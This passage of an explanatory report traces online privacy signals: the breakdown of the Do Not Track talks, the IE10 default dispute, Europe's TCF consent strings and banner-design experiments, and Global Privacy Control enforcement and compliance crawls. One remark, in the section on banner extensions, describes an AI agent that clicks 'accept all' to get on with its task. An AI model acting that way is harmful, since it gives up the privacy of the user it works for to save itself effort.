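| The DAA's existing opt-out | Network may keep them | Not allowed |
| The DAA's 2013 proposal | Only for permitted uses, or without the link to her | Allowed, using scores |
| The working group's June 2013 draft | Only for permitted uses, such as security | Not allowed |
| Proposals involving EFF and Stanford | Basic request data, for two weeks | Allowed for groups of 1,024 or more |

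### The rejection and the walkout

On 15 July 2013 the chairs, Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, rejected the DAA's proposal as the basis for further work and kept the June draft. Their main reason was that under the DAA's text, turning on DNT would not change targeting or data collection. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla preferred the June draft. Even the Online Publishers Association objected to the DAA's text, because people who had turned on DNT would not expect third parties to keep showing them behaviourally targeted ads.

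The DAA's supporters argued, probably correctly, that companies would adopt its text but not the June draft. The group's informal criteria for success included wide adoption and a significant change from existing practice, and members had known from the start that the two could conflict. Mike O'Neill, a member, said the DAA's proposal would produce the "null" standard that Swire had warned about.

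Some of the industry's objections were stronger. DNT mainly restricted third parties, and a company counted as a first party whenever people meant to interact with it. Large platforms that people visit directly could therefore keep collecting a lot of data, while small advertising networks that nobody visits on purpose could not. Alan Chapell and others in the group warned that this would harm competition. Their concern justified reconsidering the rules for large platforms, but not letting small networks keep profiling people who had asked them not to.

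The Stanford researcher Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate, resigned in July because he saw no "viable path to consensus". Swire left for a government appointment soon afterwards. The DAA withdrew in September, complaining in a letter that after two years the group still hadn't defined "tracking", the harm it wanted to prevent, the limits on unique identifiers or the effect of a user's choice. The DAA also argued that W3C existed to settle technical questions, not public policy, and accused Swire of abandoning W3C's procedures. AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group* includes the full letter.

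Much of this criticism was fair, and Mayer had made the same complaint about procedure. But the DAA had itself reopened the definition of tracking that June. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an editor of the compliance document, recalled that for years both sides had at least understood that DNT would turn off targeting.

Swire had reached a similar view. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* quotes him as seeing no "workable path to a standard" with active support from both wings. John Simpson, the advocacy group's privacy director, concluded that the United States needed legislation. The IAB stayed in the working group for the time being because, its general counsel Mike Zaneis said, if only two stakeholders remained, those two would write the standard. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), another trade group, also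 stayed but later quit. NAI's *It Is Time to Move On* reports that the working group shrank from nearly 70 organizations and experts to "barely a dozen individuals".

Neither side lost much by failing to agree. With no standard, American advertising networks could carry on as before and face no legal penalty. Privacy advocates had reason to prefer no standard to a weak one, which would have let companies announce that they honoured DNT while still building profiles. Aleecia McDonald, Swire's predecessor as co-chair, made this objection to the DAA's text. The incentives had looked different in February 2012, when the White House and the FTC were pressing for a solution and the DAA promised to start honouring browser signals within nine months.

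### Does a signal count if nobody chose it?

A problem arose with that promise almost at once, when Microsoft announced on 31 May 2012 that Internet Explorer 10, the browser in Windows 8, would have DNT on by default. People could turn it off while setting up Windows.

The IAB's chief executive objected the same day in *"Do Not Track" Set to "On" By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (Rothenberg, 2012). He complained of a default that "automatically blocks content", which DNT has never done. But he was right that the DAA's promise covered only people who had "affirmatively chosen" to use the signal. In June the working group agreed that browsers should not send DNT by default.

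Roy Fielding was an editor of the DNT specification and a leading figure in Apache, the software that ran about 60 percent of websites. He then changed Apache's code to ignore the DNT header from Internet Explorer 10, with the comment that Apache "does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards". Yahoo announced that it would not recognize the browser's default signal on its own sites. The header is the same `DNT: 1` whether the user or Microsoft turned it on. Meister, in *(Keine) personalisierte Werbung*, objected that ignoring it also overrode people who explicitly didn't want tracking.

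The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* quotes Fielding's argument that DNT exists only "to express a non-default option" and protects nobody unless recipients believe a real person set it. Compliance was voluntary, and companies would give up revenue only for people who actually objected. If Microsoft sent the signal for everyone, recipients would ignore it, and people who did object would lose their only option.

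This is partly right, because websites can't tell which users would have chosen a setting that is on by default. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 users would turn DNT on themselves. If it is off by default, websites receive 200 signals, all of which reflect a choice. If it is on by default and nobody turns it off, websites receive 1,000 signals, but only 200 come from users who would have chosen it.

But someone who hasn't chosen a setting may still have a preference. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 would refuse tracking if asked. If DNT is on by default, the signal is right for those 700 and wrong for the other 300. If DNT is off by default and websites take silence as permission, the outcome is right for the 200 who turn it on and the 300 who don't mind tracking, and wrong for the remaining 500. The 700 is invented, though European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil rights groups that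 Meister quotes, cited American surveys in which a clear majority were not comfortable with online tracking.

EDRi's other reply was that nobody had chosen tracking either. In practice, companies could track anyone who hadn't set a preference, so the rule required evidence of a choice to refuse tracking but not to allow it. Fielding's defenders could answer that the specification never treated silence as consent and deferred to the law. That is a reasonable answer for a technical standard, but it doesn't work for American advertising companies, which had no such law to follow and decided for themselves what silence meant.

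The IAB claimed that turning Do Not Track on by default violates people's right to choose. EDRi's reply refutes this, since leaving it off is also a default. But the reply doesn't refute Fielding's prediction that recipients, whose compliance was voluntary, would ignore a signal that Microsoft had set. Yahoo soon began ignoring it.

His accusation that Microsoft "deliberately violates the standard" was too strong. There was no finished standard in 2012, and The Register noted that the draft gained its passage on user choice only after Microsoft had released a preview of Windows 8. It was also hard to separate a choice from a default. The final specification let a browser send DNT by default if choosing that browser implied a preference for privacy, and gave "UltraPrivacyFred" as an example of a name that would imply one. It also accepted a general setting such as "Privacy settings: high"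 as an expression of that preference.

An obvious solution was to ask everyone when they first opened the browser. EDRi suggested this, and the final specification allowed it. But a draft framework that the DAA's general counsel presented to the working group in spring 2013 would have kept the choice in the browser's settings panel and out of the installation process. Browser makers, regulators and some consumer groups had taken part in the talks behind that framework, and the working group never agreed to the restriction. Still, the restriction is hard to reconcile with a concern for what users really want, because it would have counted only deliberate choices while ensuring that few people came across the choice.

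Advertisers seem to have worried at least as much about the number of signals as about where they came from. In July 2013 Zaneis told the group that 20 to 25 percent of his members' users were sending DNT, that he expected the share to reach about 50 percent soon, and that treating it as an opt-out was "no longer tenable". By comparison, fewer than 2 million of the more than 300 million people in the United States had used the DAA's own opt-out. In the rule p × F + G > L, L had grown enormously while p × F stayed near zero.

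Zaneis's colleagues blamed software for much of the growth. Wiley warned that antivirus programs, browser add-ons and even Wi-Fi routers could insert the header, since Mozilla had needed only 13 lines of code for it. He said many experts expected rates above 50 percent. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for a published study to support such claims, and the W3C chairs concluded that the extent of the problem wasn't clear. But Wiley was right that websites had no technical way to check who had set the header. Websites could raise the same objection to an AI agent that refuses tracking because its provider configured it to.

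Microsoft stopped turning DNT on by default in April 2015, but few websites began to honour the signal afterwards, and Twitter, which had honoured it, stopped in May 2017. This suggests that the default was not the main obstacle, but the evidence is imperfect because the negotiations had already broken down by 2015.

### Widely used and mostly ignored

In November 2018 the search company DuckDuckGo found that about 23 percent of American adults had turned on DNT, but very few websites responded to it. Hoyt names four prominent ones that honoured it at some point: Reddit, Twitter, Medium and Pinterest. By July 2020 only Medium and Pinterest still did. Reddit and Twitter both explained that there was no accepted standard for responding to the signal. Google never supported DNT on its websites or in its analytics tools, according to an essay from the University of Oxford.

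The essay also argues that many publishers depend on advertising revenue, which explains a good deal of the failure to agree on a meaning. Its claim that a yes-or-no setting gave people no real choice about which kinds of sharing to allow is less convincing, because the exceptions in the specification allowed fairly fine distinctions. A publisher that needed tracking revenue could have asked its readers for an exception.

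Privacy Badger, a browser add-on, did offer websites a reward for respecting DNT. It blocks third parties that appear to track people, but unblocks any domain that publishes a promise to respect the signal. Advertisers showed little interest. They would presumably have had to give up tracking everyone who sent the signal in order to reach the few people who used the add-on.

W3C closed the working group on 17 January 2019. In its last phase, the group had tried to make DNT useful for obtaining consent under European privacy law. One W3C draft would have required a site to keep a permanent record of what it had told users before they agreed to an exception. In the closing notice, Jia (2019) explained only that "adoption has not proceeded". The final specification also reported no signs of planned support from browsers, third parties or anyone else.

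Apple removed DNT from Safari early in 2019 because trackers could use the header for fingerprinting. It was the first major browser maker to do so. Most people didn't send the header, so those who did were slightly easier to recognize. The effect was small by itself. If 23 percent of people send the header, it reduces the number of people a tracker must distinguish between by a factor of about four, although trackers combine many such clues. But DNT did so little for users that even a small risk was a reason to drop it. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2019 to make websites honour Do Not Track requests, but it had made no progress a year later.

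DNT's one notable success in court came after W3C had abandoned it. LinkedIn stated on its website that it did not respond to DNT signals. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued, and on 24 August 2023 the Berlin Regional Court ruled that the notice was misleading because it implied the signal had no legal significance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people use automated means to object to the processing of their data. According to vzbv's statement, reproduced in Baycloud's *Do Not Track still matters, in Europe as well as the US*, the court held that a DNT signal is an effective objection.

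The court didn't have to decide which of the working group's definitions of tracking was correct, because the GDPR already provided a right to object and DNT was only a way to exercise it. GPC, DNT's successor in the United States, relies on privacy laws in much the same way.

The court ordered LinkedIn only to stop suggesting that it was free to ignore DNT, not to obey it, as Meyer (2023) pointed out in *The ‘Do Not Track’ saga is not over*. TechRadar's *Do-Not-Track is back on track* overstated the ruling by reporting that companies must respect the setting. The court rejected a further claim about DNT on procedural grounds. The judgment was not final, and LinkedIn said it would appeal. California law had required LinkedIn to disclose how it treated DNT, which gave vzbv something to sue over; a company that ignored the signal without saying so would have been harder to catch.

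## What happened when the law required consent but websites designed the question?

European law went further than Do Not Track by barring companies from tracking people online without their consent, so silence counts as a refusal. But the law left it to websites to ask for consent, and they do so in banners that they or their suppliers design.

### Why Europe got banners

The ePrivacy Directive requires a website to obtain consent before it stores tracking data on someone's device or reads it back. The exception is data the service strictly needs, such as a cookie that keeps a customer logged in. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, defines valid consent. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven requirements: consent must be obtained before any data collection, freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous, readable and accessible, and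 revocable. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Banners follow from the opt-in rule, though neither law prescribes them. A header like `DNT: 1` can convey a refusal, but that doesn't help a website, which must treat silence as a refusal anyway. The website needs consent for particular purposes, and a general browser setting is a poor way to get it.

Browser makers had little reason to step in. Many of them profit from data sharing, as the think tank Bruegel points out. The European Commission did propose browser-based choices in November 2025, in a new Article 88b of the GDPR, but the Council of the EU dropped the article from its position the following June, according to Zimmeck, in *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?*

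### From a click to an advertising company

IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework* (TCF) was the advertising industry's response to the GDPR. It has three kinds of participant: publishers, which run the websites; vendors, which are mostly advertising and measurement companies; and consent management platforms, which supply the banners. At the end of 2025 there were 953 registered vendors and 181 consent management platforms, according to PPC Land.

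1. The site loads a banner from its supplier. The banner offers choices about vendors from a central register, the Global Vendor List, in which each company has a number, and about 11 standard purposes. Purpose 1 is storing or reading information on a device, purpose 3 is building an advertising profile, and purpose 4 is using that profile to choose advertisements.
2. Ana answers, and the supplier's software encodes her answers as a "TC string". Consently's *The TC String Explained* describes a field of 24 bits with one bit per purpose. If Ana agrees only to purposes 1, 3 and 4, the field reads 1011 followed by twenty zeros. Another field records her answer for each vendor.
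3. The software stores the string in her browser. Vendors' scripts on the page can read it by calling a function named `__tcfapi`.
4. When the page requests an advertisement, the string goes with the request to advertising exchanges and on to companies that might bid. Each company should decode the string and do only what Ana allowed.

People can't read the result. An example from the advertising company Verve, in *IAB TCF 2.3*, begins `COsbk4AOSbk4AnWAAAENAwCg`.

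Under the TCF's rules, only purposes 1 and 3 to 6 require consent. For the other six, such as measuring how well advertisements perform, a vendor can rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using data without asking first. Morel, Santos and colleagues (2026) report in *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* that early versions of the framework allowed this for every purpose. Personalized advertising lost the exemption only in 2023, they write. They cite legal research arguing that measurement should require consent too. They also mention websites that charged people a fee to avoid tracking and then used legitimate interest to track the people who paid.

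A refusal doesn't stop the page from contacting advertising companies. The site sends its normal requests with the refusal attached and relies on the recipients to discard the data. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls this a "fundamental design flaw" of online advertising. It is a form of privacy by policy that depends on promises from several companies instead of one.

### Where a false "yes" gets in

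A TC string may not reflect what a visitor chose, because the banner supplier's software can record consent before the visitor has chosen anything. Morel and colleagues summarize an early crawl of 560 websites that used the TCF, which found potential violations on 54 percent of them, including consent stored in advance. The crawl is now mostly of historical interest because IAB Europe has replaced the versions it covered, but *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) still lists premature consent among the known errors of banner suppliers.

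Websites can also continue to register consent after a user withdraws it. Between March and June 2024, Kancherla and colleagues accepted cookies on websites and then withdrew their consent. On 22 of the 136 TCF sites where they could check the consent string, it still recorded consent. On 101 sites, third parties that had received the original consent were not informed of the withdrawal. This second failure is less clearly a breach, because data protection authorities haven't set specific rules for informing third parties, but it better explains why withdrawing consent can have so little effect.

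Consent signals can also be falsified. Advertisers pay more when they have permission to target someone, so a publisher or banner supplier has a motive to change a refusal into consent. AdExchanger noted after a 2022 ruling on the framework that neither IAB Europe nor the advertisers could detect this, either during the auction or later. P3P's compact policies had the same weakness.

An accurate string may not help much either. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) shows how consent on one website carries over into visits to others. If Ana accepts cookies on a recipe site, an advertising company can set a cookie in her browser. When she later opens a news site that uses the same company, her browser can send the company that cookie before she has answered the news site's banner.

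Morel and colleagues downloaded 4,482 popular Android apps and found that 576 used the TCF, an industry consent standard. They then checked whether the apps transmitted the phone's advertising ID, a number unique to the device. After the researchers answered the banners, 66.2 percent of the apps they analyzed shared the ID without consent. In a separate test, 55.3 percent shared it before anyone touched the banner. Fifteen apps stored the user's answer only if it was yes, so people who refused saw the banner again every time they opened the app.

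### What a refusal achieved in 2026

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) reports the newest large crawl. In May 2026, the researchers visited 3,000 websites from the UK, which kept the EU's consent rules after Brexit but has since exempted some low-risk cookies. Of the 2,061 sites that loaded, 1,058 showed a banner. A third of the banners had no direct way to refuse, and another 17 percent had one but made it less prominent than "accept". The researchers count both groups as violations, but the second is more debatable because they say only that unequal prominence "may" invalidate consent.

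They also counted requests to known trackers.

| Stage of the visit | Sites | Average tracker requests | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 1,058 | 43.4 | 16 |
| After accepting | 899 | 218.5 | 51 |
| After refusing | 602 | 44.5 | 18 |

Tracker requests rose on 62 percent of the 602 sites after a refusal, but the average hardly changed, and part of the small difference may arise because the figures being compared cover different sets of sites. The count also doesn't distinguish requests from new trackers from repeated requests by trackers already there. The more useful comparison covers the 590 sites where the crawler managed both to accept and to refuse. Refusing led to fewer tracker requests than accepting on 451 of them.

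A refusal usually prevents most of the extra tracking that consent would trigger, but it doesn't stop whatever was running before the visitor answered. Some of that earlier activity may be lawful, but the law requires consent to come first, and a median of 16 tracker requests before any choice is hard to reconcile with that requirement. A 2023 study of 97,000 European websites by Bouhoula and colleagues, cited by Clarke and Mehrnezhad, found that 65.4 percent of sites with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal.

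### Hiding one button

Crawls can show how common a design is, but not how it affects people. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) measured those effects in *Designing Consent*, using a randomized field experiment. They recruited American Chrome users to install an extension that displayed its own consent banners, replacing a site's banner if there was one. The extension then tried to enter each person's choice in the website's real consent form, so the answers had consequences. The 563 people in the final sample first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed normally for a week. Each time someone reached a new website, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random.

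The neutral design showed all the options on the first screen. On the assigned sites, 65 percent of answers to it were "accept all" and 24 percent were "reject all". In ordinary browsing the shares were 61 and 14 percent, and many more people closed the banner. The next table gives the change from those figures in percentage points, with the assigned sites first and ordinary browsing second.

| Design | Accept all | Reject all |
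|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" only behind a settings button | +8.3 / +5.4 | −17.8 / −9.4 |
| "Accept all" only behind a settings button | −46.4 / −42.7 | +19.3 / +8.6 |
| "Accept all" on top, other options grey | +3.5 / +3.1 | −1.7 / −1.6 |
| "Accept all" on top | +2.0 / +3.8 | −0.7 / −0.1 |
| "Reject all" on top | +0.3 / +0.4 | +1.4 / +2.0 |

Putting "reject all" behind extra clicks cut refusals by about three-quarters on the assigned sites and two-thirds in ordinary browsing. Colour and order had far less effect. This suggests regulators should worry more about the third of banners in the UK crawl that offered no direct way to refuse than about the 17 percent where the option was faint.

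Hiding "accept all" had an even larger effect, so people aren't simply determined to share their data. Many will take whichever answer is on the first screen, or close the banner, to avoid another click, so their answers are weak evidence of what they prefer. Even so, more than half accepted when nothing made refusing harder, which suggests that a fair question would not end tracking. The sample probably leans toward acceptance, since people who let researchers record their browsing for a week may mind tracking less than most.

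The 17.8-point figure overstates what a European website gains by hiding the refusal option. Some of the people who gave up on refusing closed the banner or accepted only certain cookies, so full acceptance rose by just 8.3 points. In the United States, sites normally treat a closed banner as permission, so they also gain the people who close it. Yet 52.2 percent of participants thought closing the banner meant refusing, and only 21.7 percent thought it meant accepting.

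People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing. Over 53 websites a week, that is about six and a half minutes, which Farronato and colleagues value at $4. They used a statistical model of people's choices to estimate that choosing once in the browser instead would be worth $4.6 per person per week compared with current American practice, and $3.7 compared with the best possible banner. Almost all of the benefit is saved time. In the model, even a browser that refused all cookies for everyone did better than the best banner, although most participants preferred to accept.

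These amounts come from the model, since nobody in the experiment used a browser-level setting. The model assumes that every website has a banner, while only about half the sites in the UK crawl had one. It also assumes that websites obey the browser setting. That setting lets people accept everything, refuse everything or save a custom choice, which is more than GPC can express. In the 2025 version, the estimated gain from a browser-level choice was more than five times the gain from any improvement to banners. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026), in a summary of a revised *Designing Consent*, put it at two and a half times the gain from banning manipulative designs. In the survey responses, 62.4 percent of participants said they would prefer to choose once, against 13.4 percent who preferred to choose site by site.

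### Extensions that answer for the user

People who don't want to wait for browser makers can install an extension that handles cookie banners automatically. Demir, Urban and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Cookie Banner Interaction Tools*, compared several of these extensions on 30,000 websites from a 2022 ranking, using a separate browser for each tool. They kept the 18,445 sites that loaded reliably. The totals below are for browsers connecting from Germany.

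| Browser | Third-party cookies | Tracking requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extension, banners unanswered | 220,242 | 1,918,446 |
| Consent-O-Matic, refusing everything | 213,346 | 1,891,632 |
| Ninja Cookie, refusing everything | 212,961 | 1,917,446 |
| I don't care about cookies | 227,833 | 1,977,747 |
| The researchers' own tool, accepting everything | 280,363 | 2,160,654 |
| CookieBlock | 91,657 | 2,087,911 |

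The tools that refused everything did hardly better than leaving the banner alone, partly because many sites wait for an answer before they set more cookies, so refusing changes little. The tools also failed to handle many banners. In a manual check, the extensions dealt with an average of 65 percent of banners, and Consent-O-Matic recognizes only banners from certain suppliers. The totals also include many sites with no banner, which makes every difference in the table smaller.

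The most popular cookie-banner extension, "I don't care about cookies", had more than 1.2 million users in early 2023. It is designed to spare users the banners, and when it can't hide one, it usually accepts the cookies. Someone who installed it for privacy would have been better off without it. An AI agent that clicks "accept all" to get on with its task also gives up the user's privacy for convenience.

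CookieBlock ignores the banner and deletes unwanted cookies itself. It cut third-party cookies by 58 percent without any website's cooperation. But deleting a cookie doesn't stop the page from contacting a tracker, and pages made 9 percent more tracking requests than with no extension. Demir and colleagues recommend combining banner tools with software that blocks trackers.

### Who answers for the string?

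In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled that the TCF broke the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to propose a remedy. IAB Europe appealed, disputing that it was a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which held in March 2024 that a TC string can be personal data, particularly if someone can link it to an IP address. The court also held that IAB Europe shares responsibility for recording people's preferences. That responsibility doesn't extend to what companies do with the data afterwards unless IAB Europe helps decide that too, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

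The Belgian Market Court applied this on 14 May 2025, and both sides claimed victory. The regulator's statement, *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), emphasizes that the court confirmed the infringements and the fine. IAB Europe (2025) emphasized that the court had annulled the 2022 decision and confirmed the association's "limited role". The annulment was on procedural grounds. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties went further than either side. MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025) quotes him as saying the decision shows that the consent system "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans". The crawls give him some support, but the judgment was about version 2.0 of the system, which IAB Europe had already replaced.

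In January 2026 the Market Court annulled the regulator's approval of a plan to change the framework because, according to IAB Europe (2026), the plan covered matters outside the association's responsibility. The association that writes the rules for the string therefore isn't legally responsible for whether advertising companies obey it. Each company is responsible for itself, and a regulator would have to pursue them one at a time.

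IAB Europe does police its members. PPC Land reports that IAB Europe opened 587 procedures against vendors in 2025, up from 269 the year before, and temporarily suspended vendors 41 times. It also opened 51 procedures against banner suppliers and suspended one. According to the banner supplier Usercentrics, tampering with consent strings can lead to permanent expulsion, but only after four instances within 12 months. This threshold is lenient because outsiders can rarely detect tampering.

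Regulators have imposed much larger fines on individual websites. In January 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them. Google began adding a "reject all" button to its European banners that spring. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million, in both cases partly over cookies set without valid consent.

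### How much the legal duty changed

The best evidence that the law changed behaviour comes from Demir and colleagues' study. They visited the same websites from Germany and the United States, using the same browser without any extension, and left every banner unanswered. The American browser collected 586,267 third-party cookies, compared with 220,242 for the German one, and made a third more tracking requests. Advertising markets differ between the two countries, so the law may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is far larger than any effect anyone can show for P3P or Do Not Track.

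The law had less effect on the banner itself. In the rule p × F + G > L, the fines raised p × F, at least for large companies. Smaller sites run less risk, and in the UK crawl the least popular group left an average of 34.3 cookies after a refusal, compared with 12.8 across all sites, though neglect could explain this as well as a calculated risk could. A site that writes its own banner can also reduce L, the revenue it loses by honouring refusals, which the rule treats as outside the site's control. On the experiment's assigned websites, moving "reject all" behind a settings button cut the share of people who didn't accept everything from 35 to about 27 percent. The site can then honour every refusal and still track more people than it could have with a neutral question.

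## Does legal force make a preference signal work?

European law required websites to get consent but let them word the request. Several American states instead let companies sell a visitor's data until the visitor objects, but the browser can send that objection, and companies are breaking the law if they ignore it. GPC therefore has the legal backing that DNT lacked, and it has worked better. Only a handful of prominent sites ever honoured DNT, while a little under half of the sites that researchers have been able to check honour GPC. Compliance is still poor, given that the duty has applied in California since January 2021.

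### One header with a statute behind it

A browser with GPC switched on adds the `Sec-GPC: 1` header to its requests and sets a matching property, `navigator.globalPrivacyControl`, that scripts on the page can read. Advertising software tends to use the property because the auction for an advertising slot leaves no time to wait for a server to inspect the header, according to PPC Land. The browser fixes both values when a page starts loading, so switching GPC on takes effect only from the next page. A server must treat any value other than 1 as if the header were absent. According to MDN's *Sec-GPC*, a missing header can mean that the user hasn't decided or doesn't mind.

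The header reaches only the servers the browser contacts. A publisher that passes data to others has to translate the signal into another format, usually the advertising industry's Global Privacy Platform.

A site can also publish a small file, `/.well-known/gpc.json`, to announce that it supports GPC. More than 385,000 sites had done so by August 2026, according to the editors' submission in W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026). The file shows that a site knows about the signal but doesn't prove that the site obeys it. A P3P compact policy didn't prove compliance either, but sites have less reason to lie in a GPC file because no major browser rewards them for having one.

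In California, a regulation, section 7025, requires a business that receives an opt-out signal to treat it "as a valid request to opt-out of sale/sharing". Colorado keeps an official list of signals that businesses must honour, and GPC is the only one on it. Connecticut relies on informal guidance. The number of states with a binding rule is uncertain. GPC's editors say at least five, while other published counts range from eight to twelve, depending partly on how they treat laws whose detailed rules are unfinished.

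### Why "do not sell or share" is easier to enforce

The DNT working group spent years arguing over what "track" meant. GPC's designers could skip that argument because California's privacy law, passed in 2018 before GPC existed, defines the relevant terms. A sale is a transfer of personal information to a third party for money or anything else of value. Sharing is a transfer for advertising based on what someone does across different companies' sites, even if nobody pays.

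Both definitions describe data moving from one company to another. The DNT group discussed tracking largely in terms of what a company kept in its own database and for how long, which no outsider could inspect. If Ana visits a news site with GPC on, an investigator can repeat her visit and see whether the page sends her cookie to an advertising network, without needing to know how long the network would have kept it.

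GPC is also easier to enforce because it requires less of companies. The news site may still record everything Ana reads there and use it to choose what to show her. GPC doesn't require anyone to delete old records either. Large platforms that people visit directly keep most of their data, which is the competition problem some members raised about DNT.

In a talk at the same session, Christo Wilson listed three ways for a publisher to comply. It can leave the advertising company's code out of the page, contact the company without giving it personal data, or send the data and put the company into a restricted "service provider" mode. An outsider can check the first from a browser. Restricted mode looks almost the same from outside as ignoring the signal, because the company still receives the data and only its promise about how it will use the data changes.

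Some data transfers don't show up in a browser. A publisher can collect data on its own server and forward it to Meta through a tool called the Conversions API. PPC Land points out that the transfer includes nothing to indicate that the visitor had sent a preference signal. If regulators test only the transfers visible in a browser, companies have a reason to share data from their servers instead.

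The regulation also avoids most of the argument over defaults. Yahoo could ignore Internet Explorer 10's DNT header by arguing that Microsoft, not the user, had chosen it. California requires companies to act once they receive the signal, so they can't substitute their own guess about who switched it on. GPC's draft lets intermediaries add the header if they have reason to believe the user wants it. Advertisers had complained when Wi-Fi routers could do this with DNT.

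### Penalties since 2022

Unlike P3P, GPC soon had an active enforcer. California reached its first GPC settlement, with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, 20 months after the duty took effect. The attorney general brought the Sephora, Healthline and Disney cases. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, brought the others.

| Company | Date | Penalty | Failures included |
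|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignoring GPC opt-outs |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Setting 118 advertising cookies after three kinds of opt-out |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Offering no effective opt-out, including through GPC |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Failing to carry out opt-outs |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.1 million | Inadequate ways to opt out |
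| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Ignoring signals while denying that it sold or shared data |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Ignoring browser signals |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Failing to process signals and making opting out needlessly hard |

California also won $12.75 million from General Motors in May 2026, but that case concerned data from connected cars.

Most of these penalties cover several failures, some of which look more like neglect than strategy. Investigators in the Healthline case had opted out through the banner, a link on the site and GPC. FedEx's web form for privacy requests didn't apply to online trackers, and its cookie controls didn't work properly, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). Polaris's "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker, as De La Torre reported in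 *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (2026). The joint Polaris investigation also led to Minnesota's first action under its own privacy law.

The orders that come with the fines may matter more than the money. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes quarterly tests of Hertz's opt-outs on different browsers and phones, and a review of each new tracker before Hertz adds it to a site. In a separate case, the agency gave the clothing company Filson 30 days to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies. Filson can't resume until it certifies that it meets a detailed list of conditions. Its fine was only $217,987 because the company showed that it couldn't afford a multimillion-dollar one. A fine of that size might not cancel out the revenue that made non-compliance worthwhile, but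 the order to stop takes that revenue away.

In September 2025, CalPrivacy and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation and wrote to businesses that seemed to be ignoring opt-outs. The law firm Freshfields warned its clients in *OOPS! States Crack Down on Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance* (2025) that anyone with a browser extension, including customers and lawyers looking for a class action, can test whether a site honours the signal. In March 2026, the retailer Ace Hardware was sued for wiretapping over trackers that allegedly kept running after people opted out.

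Since January 2026, a business in California must also show visitors whether it has processed their signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored", which was previously optional. This helps users, who otherwise can't see whether anything happened. It also helps prosecutors, because a site that displays those words while still sending the visitor's data to an advertising network is making a false statement in plain English, unlike a site that used a made-up P3P code.

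On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed further rules that would mention GPC by name and require businesses to honour a signal before loading any trackers used to sell or share data. This would deal with the late-loading consent software that Wilson described. The rules would also clarify how the signal applies to pseudonymous profiles and to cookie syncing, where advertising companies match their separate identifiers for the same person. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

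### How many websites comply?

For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly crawled 11,708 sites. They looked for four records that a site can use to show a visitor's opt-out status: two advertising industry strings, a cookie called OptanonConsent, and the GPC support file. They counted a site as compliant if every one of these records it used showed the visitor as opted out.

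| Crawl | Sites in the count | Opted the visitor out |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 43% |
| April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% |

These percentages leave out most of the sites that appeared to sell or share data, because only about a third of those sites used any of the four records. If all the others ignored GPC, the compliance rate would be about 15 percent, but some may have honoured it without leaving a record, for instance by not loading the advertising code. The study also can't establish whether advertising companies obeyed the records, and much has gone wrong at that stage with consent strings in Europe. All three crawls took place before the penalties of 2025 and 2026, so they cover a period when the law was in force but California had punished hardly anyone for ignoring GPC.

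In March 2026 the company webXray audited 7,634 popular sites from a home internet address in California. PPC Land reports that 55 percent of the sites set advertising cookies despite an active GPC signal. Google failed to honor the signal 86 percent of the time. webXray also tested 11 consent management platforms that Google had certified, and none of them blocked Google's cookies after an opt-out.

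webXray sells its findings to litigators, so it has a commercial interest in finding violations. It estimated the total liability at $5.8 billion, which comes to about $1.4 million per failing site. That is roughly what companies have been paying, but only a tiny fraction of them have paid anything.

An advertising cookie also doesn't prove that a sale took place. Google says in its product documentation that it receives GPC signals directly from users in the relevant states and switches to "restricted data processing" without any action by the publisher. In that mode, Google shows only non-personalized ads, which aren't targeted by interests, demographics or any location more precise than a city. If Google does this, some of the failures webXray recorded may be lawful. The audit still shows that Google can set a cookie in the browser of someone who has opted out, and that the user has to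 rely on Google's account of what happens next. Restricted data processing also doesn't stop the ad request from reaching outside bidders.

The pass rate was about 45 percent in both 2024 and 2026, but the match is probably a coincidence. Hausladen and colleagues read records of consent, while webXray counted cookies on a different list of sites. No one has published a measurement that would show whether the recent fines worked.

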